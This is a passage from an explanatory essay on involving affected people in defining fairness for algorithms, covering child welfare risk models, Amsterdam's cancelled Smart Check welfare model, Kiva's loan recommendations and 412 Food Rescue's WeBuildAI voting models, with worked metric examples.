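The percentages are shares of answers, and each person could give five answers per criterion. Each person gave the same answer on equalized odds for all five attributes, so the 66.7% comes from eight people. This is weak evidence for a ranking, and Cheng and colleagues call the preference slight. The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages.

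Many participants wanted the model to be as accurate as possible and equally accurate for everyone, which fits equalized odds. They disagreed about what to do when it can't be both. S8, a social worker, rejected equalized odds because she did not want to lower accuracy for any group. P3, a parent, would accept lower accuracy for one group so that it matched another group's.

Only three of the 12 wanted demographic parity for age, since several thought younger children were at greater risk. Six wanted it for race, although the overrepresentation of Black children in foster care is one of the most commonly cited signs of bias in child welfare. Six wanted the model to ignore race. P3 feared that using it would allow systemic racism, while S1 thought the model needed to know a family's race to counteract bias.

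S4 went further and wanted the model to prioritize people of colour over white people, reasoning that such systems should help those who need it. This makes sense if a high-risk prediction brings help, but a Black mother who fears losing her child could describe the same rule as discrimination. To apply demographic parity or equalized odds, somebody has to say which decision is favourable. In child welfare, the answer may differ between the child and the parent, or between two families with different experiences of the agency.

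The yes-or-no answers are also hard to combine because people understood the questions differently. Some thought the interviewer was asking whether equal rates would be enough for fairness, others whether fairness required equal rates, and others whether anyone should force the model to have them. P1 thought similar rates were ideal but answered no to demographic parity for every attribute, so a developer could wrongly conclude from his answers that he didn't care about unequal rates.

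People agreed even less about individual cases. They were unanimous on only one of the 14 pairs, in which one child's case involved a more serious allegation. When the only difference was age, six people prioritized the younger child and five wanted equal treatment. S6 called one low-risk prediction unfair because the child's only parent was accused of substance abuse. She didn't compare the prediction with anything. She thought the model had got this child's case wrong, and that complaint can't be captured by comparing children or groups.

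### What families and workers said in open workshops

In *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare services, agency employees and service providers. They asked participants about their concerns and how comfortable they were with the use of algorithms in child welfare decisions. Distrust of the existing system contributed greatly to participants' discomfort. A later literature review, *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), reports that participants also worried about bias, opaque calculations, missing context and the effect on caseworkers' own decisions.

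Cheng, Chouldechova and colleagues report that families and workers in the workshops saw considerable benefit in some of the proposed uses, but wanted a human involved in the decision.

Stapleton (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, reports on seven design workshops with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it. The workshops addressed whether agencies should use predictive models at all, a question earlier researchers had seldom asked. Participants worried that the models perpetuate or worsen existing problems. They suggested ways to use data to support families, as well as "low-tech or no-tech alternatives" to prediction. Stapleton concludes that researchers might work with affected communities even to circumvent or oppose child welfare agencies. Stapleton had also worked on the study by Cheng and colleagues a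 year earlier, which treated people's views as a way to improve a model.

Objections to the data are especially hard to capture in a fairness metric. In her book *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks argues that these tools oversample the poor, because families who rely on public services leave more government records. Unequal reporting causes a similar problem. Suppose callers report 50 of every 1,000 white families and 100 of every 1,000 Black families, and 80% of the reported families in both groups are safe. If the model wrongly flags a quarter of the safe families in each group, its false positive rate is 25% for both, but it has wrongly flagged 10 of every 1,000 white families and 20 of every 1,000 Black families. The model still meets the false positive condition of equalized odds, because the rate is calculated only from families who have been reported.

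The open question may not fully explain what came up in the workshops, because the participants also differed. Brown and Stapleton both included people with direct experience of the system, whereas Cheng and colleagues interviewed social work students and parents from outside it. Asking the 12 interviewees the question about use, or the 35 workshop participants the metric questions, would have shown how much the wording mattered.

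### Why a question about metrics cannot record a refusal

Cheng and colleagues encouraged participants to say if they were uncomfortable with the use of algorithms in certain cases. They thought such feedback "may be incorporated into the algorithm re-training process", but retraining cannot satisfy someone who does not want a model used at all.

The structured questions gave people no way to say that they objected to the tool itself. One asked whether a fair algorithm should have equal accuracy for different groups. A mother who opposes the tool might say yes because equal errors would be less bad, or no in protest, and she would be counted as a supporter or an opponent of equalized odds. Someone comparing two cases could answer "not comfortable", but so could people who found the comparison too complicated. In every case, the researchers would need the person's explanation to know that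 they objected to the tool.

Formal fairness metrics also miss objections to the system itself. A model that flags nobody, or everybody, satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. Until 2007, Amsterdam's welfare department had a policy of visiting every applicant at home, which is close to flagging everybody. Under such a policy, every group has the same chance of a visit, and so do the people in each group who have done nothing wrong. Neither metric would help someone who objects to officials searching people's homes.

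People who refuse a system are questioning whether an agency may do something to people at all, or how much of it, while most group metrics measure how the agency distributes it. Researchers could easily record a refusal by asking whether the system should be used before they ask about metrics, but they would then have to report a result that no developer can build into the model.

### What Amsterdam asked its welfare recipients

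In Amsterdam, welfare recipients could refuse, and the city had to respond. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the case and published their findings in several places, including the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model that was meant to take over from caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications to send for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of applications with errors.

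The city had reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Smart Check used an explainable model with 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

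In the autumn of 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The officials wanted advice on how to design the model, but the members wanted to know whether it would help or hurt them. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had distrusted it from the start.

After two more meetings, the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate. By then the city had dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's feedback.

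Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. That may explain the members' distrust, but it doesn't refute their argument about proportionality. If 30 of 1,000 applicants commit fraud and the city investigates 70, at least 40 investigations will find no fraud, even if the model catches every offender. Smart Check also looked for applications with honest mistakes, so the 3% fraud rate is not quite the right figure for it. The argument also applies to caseworkers, who flagged about 7% of people under the old process. Van der Vliet accepted this and said the council had always considered that process discriminatory too.

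### The city's definition of fairness

The city, meanwhile, chose a fairness metric. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the technical part of the investigation, calls it the false positive share. It is the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags:

false positive share = wrongly flagged applicants / all applicants in the group

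Officials chose this definition because needless investigations do harm, and they wanted every group to bear that burden equally. They rejected a metric that measures how many of the people flagged were innocent, because they thought it was more about efficiency. None of the changes that the investigation attributes to the Participation Council concerned this choice.

The figures for the original model show how much depended on it.

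| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But among people who gave no cause for investigation, they were 70% more likely. The difference arises because:

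false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that does not warrant investigation

About 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants were innocent. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of all applicants in each group, the city's measure would have shown equality. But an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant. Someone who filled in the form correctly would probably care more about this second comparison, which is predictive equality with a flag as the outcome.

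The labels also came from investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. If investigators judged non-Dutch applicants too harshly, the city's measure would not detect it, just as equal opportunity does not detect a recruiter's bias in hiring data.

### From a promising test to a failed pilot

The city first tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing such a system, and found that the caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

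To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants. They did the reverse for applications that had not warranted investigation. This almost eliminated the gap in the false positive share between the two groups. But Lighthouse Reports found that the disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the model already treated worse than other applicants, had grown. The city said it had not checked for bias against people with children.

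In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The pilot increased the number of investigations, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for a flag was probably too low, which the city could have fixed, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance might account for some of it, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If it wrongly flagged 55 of 800 women and 45 of 800 men, the women's rate would be 22% higher, but an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. If it wrongly flagged 275 of the women and 225 of the men, the women's rate would still be 22% higher, but an unbiased model would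 produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. Some of the team wanted another year of testing, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

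The Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier. Van der Vliet said that possible discrimination was one reason the group had opposed the pilot, so the results supported part of its case. But the city stopped because the model failed tests its own officials had set, not because welfare recipients objected. If the pilot had gone well, the Participation Council could not have prevented the city from continuing.

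After cancelling the pilot, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Neither the pilot nor its cancellation addressed the other problems the council's members had wanted the city to work on, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients.

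### Participation without power

Several researchers warn that participation can make a system look legitimate without giving participants any control over it. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and colleagues warn that organizations can co-opt participatory projects, and ask who should benefit from them. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues reviewed recent projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people, but few let them make substantive decisions.

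One criticism of such consultations is that the organization chooses the question, and usually chooses one that can't lead to the project being cancelled. It can then cite the consultation as evidence that the people affected had their say. The more useful their advice was, the more convincing this evidence looks, even if they also advised against the whole project.

Some of this applies to Amsterdam. The city's write-up on Openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, concludes that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in developing the Smart Check algorithm. The platform's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* presents Smart Check as an example for other civil servants. The guide credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" and notes that the city discontinued the algorithm, but omits that the Participation Council had called for the city to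 do so. Its reading list includes an article that assesses participation in AI by how much power citizens get.

The city's public Algorithm Register is also incomplete. Its *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, does not give the pilot's results. The entry marks Smart Check as out of use, but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than staff do.

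Officials changed the model in response to the council and gave journalists the code and internal documents, so the accusation of participation-washing goes too far if it means that the city only pretended to listen. The council was weak because, legally, it could only advise. The municipality abolished it on 24 January 2024, saying that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the city was punishing the council for its opposition.

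A successor council followed a year later. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive appoints its six to twelve members, who may give advice on any plan or project for carrying out the welfare law, whether or not the executive asks for it. The executive must expressly consider advice that arrives on time, but need not follow it. If the city proposed another model like Smart Check, recipients would have better support from officials, but still no veto. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The municipality says this lets other people have a turn, but it also excludes everyone who learned from the Smart Check dispute as a member.

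### When the system will run anyway

Defenders of narrower participation can reply that a say over error rates is better than none. Agencies often use a system regardless of what researchers think, and families will live with its errors in the meantime. If workshop participants reject the system, those errors may remain unchanged.

Smart Check offers some support for this. Without error tests, the city might have deployed a model that wrongly flagged non-Western applicants at almost twice the rate of Western ones. The tests in the pilot then gave Groot Wassink a reason to stop. But the city's own analysts designed and ran those tests, so the tests are better evidence for measuring errors than for letting recipients choose the metric. The council's clearest contribution was getting variables removed, and nobody has shown how that affected people's chances of a needless investigation.

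Recipients who have a say in how error rates compare between groups also need a say in how high those rates can be. Suppose a model wrongly flags 12% of 5,000 innocent women and 10% of 5,000 innocent men, 1,100 people in all. The rates could be made equal by lowering the women's to 10%, which would spare 100 women, or by raising the men's to 12%, which would wrongly flag another 100 men. Recipients could guard against the second outcome by setting one maximum rate of wrongful flags for all groups. Such a limit comes closer to what the council meant by disproportionate, and if it were low enough, it could rule out the system altogether.

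The phrase "will run anyway" also deserves some suspicion, because officials who want a project to go ahead have an interest in calling it inevitable. Smart Check was not inevitable. In October 2023, a few weeks before it ended, the city executive wrote in a letter that doing without any algorithms was neither possible nor desirable. Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) gave examples such as checking whether drivers had paid for parking and stepping in early when residents have problem debts. That may be right, but the Participation Council had asked the city to drop only one algorithm. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed Smart Check, suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

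People can reject a system and still say how to limit its damage. The Participation Council gave the city advice on variables, which the city took, and then asked the city to stop. Researchers could allow for both responses by first asking people whether the agency should use the system and why, then which limits they would want if the agency used it anyway. They would have to report the two answers together, because publishing only the limits would again make an opponent of the system look like a supporter of some metric.

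Recent evidence suggests that safeguards alone won't persuade most opponents. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarizes a study of benefit recipients in which offering a right to appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change people's basic rejection of it. The summary still recommends involving vulnerable groups in developing such systems. This would be reasonable if those groups could also decide against a system, but the study gives little reason to expect that consulting them on the details would change their minds.

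Experts have not settled whether governments should use these systems either. Hilde Weerts, an algorithmic fairness researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, finds it hard to say whether governments should use algorithms to detect fraud if they cannot rule out discrimination. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an April 2026 interview in Cursor, she suggests that preventing fraud might be better.

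Some of what recipients want has little to do with algorithms. In a doctoral thesis by Kersing (2026), Ceylan describes Dutch welfare benefits as a trap that leaves people more damaged than before. Ceylan wants citizens to be able to see everything the municipality holds on them, including case managers' notes. The municipality could grant that request whether a model or a caseworker reads the applications.

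## Microlending at Kiva: employees speaking for borrowers and lenders

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could advise on Smart Check but had no power to stop it. At Kiva, a US nonprofit that raises small loans online, researchers asked employees, who do have power over the system, what would make its loan recommendations fair. No borrower took part in either of the two studies.

### How a loan request reaches a lender

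In late November 2026, Kiva's loan page *Can you help russ support Las Gladiolas Group?* showed a photograph of a women's group in Mexico and told the story of a member who mills seed. The group had raised 70% of the $5,400 it wanted, with 17 days to go. Lenders contribute at least $25, earn no interest, and can lend the money again once it is repaid. According to Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues, Kiva had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries by early 2026.

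Outside the United States, Kiva works through lending partners, local organizations that pay out the loans and collect the repayments. They usually pay the borrower before the request goes online. Bollinger and Yao (2018), in *Risk Transfer versus Cost Reduction on Two-Sided Microfinance Platforms*, report that only 5% of loans are paid out after full funding. If Kiva seldom recommends a request, the borrower usually has the money already, and the harm falls on the lending partner and the people who apply to it next.

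*A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation*, by Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, describes how Kiva's website recommended loans in 2022. Lenders saw rows of loans with themes such as "almost funded". An algorithm picked ten of about 20 possible rows, favouring those from which people had been adding loans to their baskets. One row depended on the lender's own history, and nearly all the others put popular loans first. Kiva also sent personalized emails to lenders who had money from repaid loans to spend.

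Most loans filled within four days, but the rest often took nearly the full 30 days of their listing. In 2021 Kiva tested a new row, "Spotlighted by Kiva", for loans unlikely to fill that day. Logged-in users added loans from it to their baskets 38% more often than from the row it replaced, and other visitors did so 126% more often. Activity in the remaining rows did not change significantly, so Kiva kept the new row.

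The result is encouraging, but the stated goal was to equalize the time loans take to fill, and the test counted only baskets. The new row also replaced one for group loans, so during the test, groups like Las Gladiolas lost a prominent place to other neglected borrowers.

### Four ideas of fairness among 23 employees

Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 Kiva employees from nine teams in five countries for *The Many Faces of Fairness*. They asked how each person applied fairness at work and what made it difficult, then sorted the answers into four "fairness logics".

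| Logic | What fairness requires | Example at Kiva |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence-based | The best overall results | Promote loans with high impact or low risk |
| Contract-based | Equal opportunity | Promote borrowers who lack other funding |
| Character-based | Support for those who deserve it | Let lenders judge borrowers by photo and story |
| Duty-based | Keeping to the right rules | Protect lenders' money, or avoid perpetuating racism |

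Smith and colleagues first tried to sort the answers by stakeholder, which did not work. They then drew the four logics from Western ethical theories that machine learning researchers often use, a bias they acknowledge. Other theories might have produced a different number of logics, so the exact number matters less than the disagreements the employees described.

One disagreement was about whether to promote women's loan requests. Historically, 80% of Kiva's loans have gone to women, who have less access to finance worldwide. But on Kiva, women's requests are more likely than men's to get funding. Suppose that in some country banks lend to 10% of women who apply and 30% of men, while Kiva's lenders fill 95% of women's requests and 80% of men's. Two employees who both want equal opportunity could disagree about what to do. One who wants demographic parity on the website would promote men's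 requests, while one who looks at the whole country would promote women's.

Another was about risk. Employees said that loans with the highest impact are often risky, because they go to people who may struggle to repay. P8 thought this conflict was overstated, since $25 lent safely comes back and can help somebody else. If a share r of each loan comes back and lenders always lend it again, $25 eventually provides:

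total lent = 25 / (1 − r)

If lenders relend every repayment, $25 funds about $694 in loans at Kiva's repayment rate of 96.4%, and $250 at a rate of 90%. The riskier loans would then have to do 2.8 times as much good per dollar to match the safer ones. But some lenders withdraw their money instead, though only 10% did so according to a 2008 remark by Premal Shah, Kiva's president, cited by Bollinger and Yao. If lenders withdraw a tenth of the repaid money each time, the totals fall to $189 and $132, and the riskier loans need to do only 1.4 times as much good per dollar. P8's argument is therefore sound, but its strength depends heavily on how much of the repaid money lenders relend.

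### Three workshops, two hours each

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues then ran three co-design workshops between December 2024 and June 2025 with nine employees from five departments. Each workshop had two to four participants and consisted of two one-hour video sessions.

In the first session, each participant told a story about a time at Kiva when they had worried about fairness. They then considered a lender who searches for a loan and has no lending history. Participants listed every factor that mattered for being as fair as possible to borrowers or to lenders, chose the three most important, and discussed how much weight each should get and whom it would help or harm. They also described the search results their choices would produce. The second session repeated the exercise for personalized emails to existing lenders, whose past loans could also count as factors.

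Besides asking for signs of high, middling and failed fairness, the researchers asked which fairness measure would be the biggest "win" for lenders but the biggest "liability" for borrowers, and the reverse. This is a good question because it makes people say who a proposal would hurt. The teams in the credit study could add one metric after another without saying this.

Each workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular were lender conversion, here meaning how many lenders lend again, and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly full. The paper gives no figures for success, midpoint or failure, so none of these indicators became a complete fairness criterion.

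### Organizational justice and three dilemmas

Researchers developed organizational justice theory to study how employers treat employees. It covers the fairness of outcomes (distributive justice), the fairness of procedures (procedural justice), and how people are treated and represented along the way (interactional justice). Interactional justice includes, for example, whether a manager explains a pay decision respectfully. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues adopted the theory after beginning to analyse the workshops, because their themes fitted its three parts.

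**Smiling photographs (interactional).** P5 said that photos humanize borrowers and help lenders identify with them. But P8 expected a large, clear picture of a smiling face to attract more loans, and thought this unfair because "we're priming them". An employee in the earlier interviews had pointed out that people in some cultures smile less in pictures. Kiva could find out who loses money by comparing the funding rates of smiling and unsmiling borrowers. But those rates would not show whether borrowers find it degrading to smile for strangers to get a loan, and the employees could only guess.

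**"Playing God" (procedural).** P4 asked how far Kiva should "play God" by telling lenders what is fair, instead of letting them choose with filters. P1 preferred the approach of a farmers' market that moves vendors between stalls so that everyone gets a good spot at some point. P4 suggested letting lenders decide at the start whether to choose for themselves or have Kiva choose.

Leaving the choice to lenders is not entirely neutral. In the interviews, P3 rejected the idea that unfunded loans are "not our fault", because Kiva makes the rules and the algorithm that present loans to people. The discussion of autonomy was also mostly about lenders. In a workplace, procedural justice protects the employee affected by a decision. At Kiva, the person affected is most obviously the borrower, who has no say in how the website ranks their request. Giving lenders more freedom could make the procedure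 fairer to them without making it fairer to borrowers.

**Equal treatment of unequal loans (distributive).** P1 doubted that it was fair to treat "every loan the same when every loan is not actually the same". The group Las Gladiolas needs 216 contributions of $25. A milk seller in Uganda, whose request appeared on Kiva's *Make a loan, change a life*, needed $150, or six contributions. If 2% of the people who see a request contribute $25, the milk seller needs 300 views and the group needs 10,800. Equal exposure would leave the group far behind, and Kiva would have to show the group's request 36 times as often to give both an equal chance of full funding. P6 was not sure that funding at the same speed was a measure of fairness.

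### Indicators for discussion instead of a score

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues turned the workshops into a list of indicators.

| Part of justice | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Interactional | Borrower characteristics such as age and gender; features of the photo, such as the emotion it conveys; depth and quality of the information given to lenders |
| Procedural | Loan characteristics such as time remaining, category and amount; share of users who search and share who rely on recommendations; users' views of the algorithmic tools |
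| Distributive | Risk to the lender against impact on the borrower; feedback on whether people consider outcomes fair |

They also suggest tracking funding rates by region, type of loan, lending partner and borrower demographics. Several entries on the list are still topics more than metrics. "Borrower characteristics", for example, can be measured only once someone specifies a quantity, such as the difference between men's and women's funding rates. Lender conversion, which was very popular in the workshops, is not on the list.

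The researchers want these indicators to serve as "boundary objects", a sociological term for things that different groups use in their own ways but still recognize as the same thing. Employees who know borrowers might look at the photo data and explain how hard it is to take a good picture, while colleagues who know lenders might explain which pictures work. The aim is for both groups to understand each other well enough to plan a next step, even if they don't fully agree.

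Combining all the indicators into one score would hide a choice between borrowers and lenders that Kiva's staff ought to discuss openly. Participants could choose indicators, but nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. A score also needs weights, and the choice of weights can determine which design scores higher. Suppose that with one page design, 80% of loans from neglected countries are fully funded and 60% of lenders return, while with another the figures are 70% and 75%. With equal weights, the second design scores higher, 72.5 to 70. If the first indicator gets 70% of the weight, the first design scores higher, 74 to 71.5.

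But discussion can continue indefinitely. Amsterdam stopped its pilot because the model failed tests that officials had set in advance, and Kiva's indicators have no such limits. Kiva could keep the indicators separate and still agree that, for instance, a funding rate below 60% for any region requires a response. The researchers plan to build a dashboard of indicators for employees, and such limits would fit well there.

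### What employees cannot say for borrowers

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues worked with employees because employees will decide together what Kiva changes and understand the trade-offs. The researchers also had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and involving borrowers around the world raises logistical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. They warn that a careless feedback system could give too much influence to the people who are most vocal or have the most time.

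These are real difficulties, and employees did raise many problems on borrowers' behalf. But most of the roles the paper describes involve engineering, designing for lenders, or dealing with lending partners and corporate donors. Much of what these employees know about borrowers may therefore come from lending partners, which have their own interests. Kiva's head of data science also co-authored both studies and helped with recruitment, an arrangement much like the one at Jobindex.

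P8 argued that lenders who keep coming back will deposit more money, so Kiva can serve more borrowers. That is plausible for the supply of money, but lender retention leaves out what the loans cost borrowers. Lending partners keep the interest, which averaged about 38% in the Kiva data that Bollinger and Yao studied. Bollinger and Yao found that a loan's interest rate had no effect on lenders' decisions. Lenders could therefore return just as often, with the same conversion, whether borrowers paid 10% or 50%.

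Using conversion as an indicator could even reward Kiva for telling lenders less. Center for Global Development's *Reflections on the Kiva Story*, an older blog post, observed that one way to raise conversion is to leave a borrower's 30% or 50% interest rate off the loan page. MIT Technology Review's *What happened to the microfinance organization Kiva* later described a lender who found that the estimated rate had suddenly become hard to find. Neither article proves that hiding rates increases lending, and it might not, given the finding that lenders ignore them. The proposed indicators also leave out the price of the loan, which a borrower would probably have mentioned.

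Employees may also be too quick to count a funded loan as a success. In discussing P6's comments on loans that borrowers fail to repay, the paper describes the outcome as positive for the borrower but as something lenders and partners might find unfair. A borrower who has fallen behind on an expensive loan may not consider the outcome positive.

People who never appear on the website are the hardest to speak for. According to Bollinger and Yao, lending partners have an incentive to choose borrowers who will appeal to Kiva's lenders. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a partner that has noticed that men's requests are funded slowly. It accepts 80 women and 40 men, and Kiva's lenders fund them all. Kiva's data would show equal funding rates for men and women, although men had half the chance of getting a loan. Researchers would have to talk to rejected applicants to find this out.

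Ekstrand and colleagues note that the interview study also left out lenders, but that earlier research had examined lenders' ideas of fairness. That research, *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), asked people how a recommender should explain its fairness goals, using Kiva as the example. This line of work has no comparable study of borrowers. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues suggest reaching them through local partners or community organizations. Community organizations seem the better choice, because borrowers who need another loan have reason not to criticize the partner that grants it. Researchers could also start with borrowers in the United States, who deal with Kiva directly and present fewer language and distance problems, though their experience would differ from that of borrowers elsewhere.

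### Running several definitions at once

Kiva does not have to choose a single definition of fairness for its recommender. Social choice theory studies how to combine many preferences into one decision, as voting does. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, used it to apply three definitions at once to microlending data from 2017:

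- A loan over $5,000 should appear near the top of lenders' lists, typically around second place.
- Loans from countries with low funding rates should get as much exposure as others, allowing for the number of loans and their position on the list.
- Loans from sectors with low funding rates should make up 20% of all recommendations.

A small program, called a fairness agent, represents each definition. It measures how close recent recommendations have come to its target and how well its loans suit the lender now visiting the site. One version of the system then holds a lottery among the agents, in which each agent's chance is proportional to:

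(1 − fairness so far) × (fit with this lender)²

If the country agent has a fairness of 0.6 and a fit of 0.5, its weight is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. A sector agent with a fairness of 0.8 and a fit of 0.8 has a weight of 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128. If the third agent is already at its target, the lottery picks the sector agent 56% of the time, even though the country agent is further from its target. The lottery therefore helps neglected countries less when the lender rarely supports them.

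The chosen agent and the ordinary recommender each rank the loans, and a voting rule merges the rankings. With the Borda rule, first place among three loans earns two points, second place one and third place none. Suppose the recommender ranks them A, B, C, and the agent, which promotes C, ranks them C, A, B. If the recommender has 60% of the vote and the agent 40%, A gets 1.6 points, C gets 0.8 and B gets 0.6, so C moves from the recommender's third place to second.

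A different rule, which adds up scores instead of ranks, worked best on the microlending data. It scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a combined measure of the three fairness goals, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. However, these tests used past data, and lenders might react differently to a changed website.

The agents that vote are also programs, and people still have to write their definitions, targets and weights. Aird and colleagues call their choice of metrics "somewhat arbitrary" and say they have not yet consulted each stakeholder group as fully as they need to. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left the system out of its experiments because each fairness concern would have needed a formula designed and calibrated separately for each of four datasets. Borrowers could help with that work, for example by saying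 whether an agent should promote cheaper loans.

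## Food donations: learning a definition from people's choices

In most of the studies so far, people had to say what they considered fair before anyone could write a formula. The main alternative is to ask them to judge particular cases and have a computer find the formula that best fits their judgements. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) did this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from grocery stores and other donors to food pantries, shelters and similar organizations.

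### Who should get the next carload

When a donor calls, a dispatcher picks a recipient organization, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher handles over 100 donations. Before the study, 20% of the recipients received 70% of the donations, largely because dispatchers chose whoever was convenient or came to mind. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save work and spread the food more evenly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for volunteers.

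Twenty-four people took part, including a couple who answered together. Three worked for the charity, eight for recipient organizations and six for donors, and seven were volunteers. All but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organizations represented them, much as Kiva's employees spoke for borrowers.

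### Two models of the same person

Each participant first spent an hour on 40 to 50 random pairs of invented recipients, saying which of the two should get a donation. Eight factors described each case: travel time, number of clients, the neighbourhood's income, poverty rate and access to fresh food, weeks since the last donation, number of recent donations, and type of food. The computer then looked for the weights that best explained the person's choices:

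μᵢ(x) = βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + … + βᵢ₈x₈

Here x₁ to x₈ are the factors, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the βs are participant i's weights. μ is the value i typically places on giving recipient x the donation. The model assumes this value varies around μ from one moment to the next, so people usually, but not always, choose the recipient with the higher μ. Suppose a volunteer has a weight of 2 on poverty and −1 on travel time. Pantry A has a poverty score of 0.8 and a travel score of 0.6, so its μ is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. Pantry B has scores of 0.3 and 0.1, so its μ is 0.5. If each value varies with a standard deviation of 1, the volunteer will choose A about 64% of the time.

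In another session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. Fifteen people later compared their rules with the model a computer had learned from their choices, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. Lee and colleagues also tested both on 50 new pairs. For the 14 people with results, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the self-written rules 78%. The learned models had an advantage because many people had retrained them after writing their rules. Even so, one volunteer's learned model predicted only 56% of her answers, compared with 80% for her own rules.

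R2, who directs a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rules over the learned model, although the model predicted 90% of his answers and his rules predicted only 76%. He thought policy should follow from principles, not from case-by-case decisions. If he is right, some of his answers were mistakes, and the learned model's higher accuracy means only that it matched his answers more often.

F3, one of the charity's employees, had the opposite reaction. The pairs made her think about daily operations, and her learned model favoured short drives. Her own rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, but she considered those rules idealistic and chose the learned model. The definition of fairness the researchers got from her thus depended on how they asked.

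### Borda voting with three voters

Lee and colleagues kept a separate model for each participant and had the models vote on every donation. Research on kidney allocation supports keeping the models separate. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticizes an earlier method because it pooled everybody's choices into one set of scores even though people's preferences varied greatly. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found that models of individuals predicted choices better than a model of the group.

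The models vote by the Borda rule, as in the microlending tests, so with m options, position k earns m − k points. Suppose three models rank a nearby pantry A, a pantry B at a middling distance, and a distant pantry C in the poorest neighbourhood:

| Voter | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | A | B | C |
| Pantry worker | C | B | A |
| Volunteer | B | A | C |

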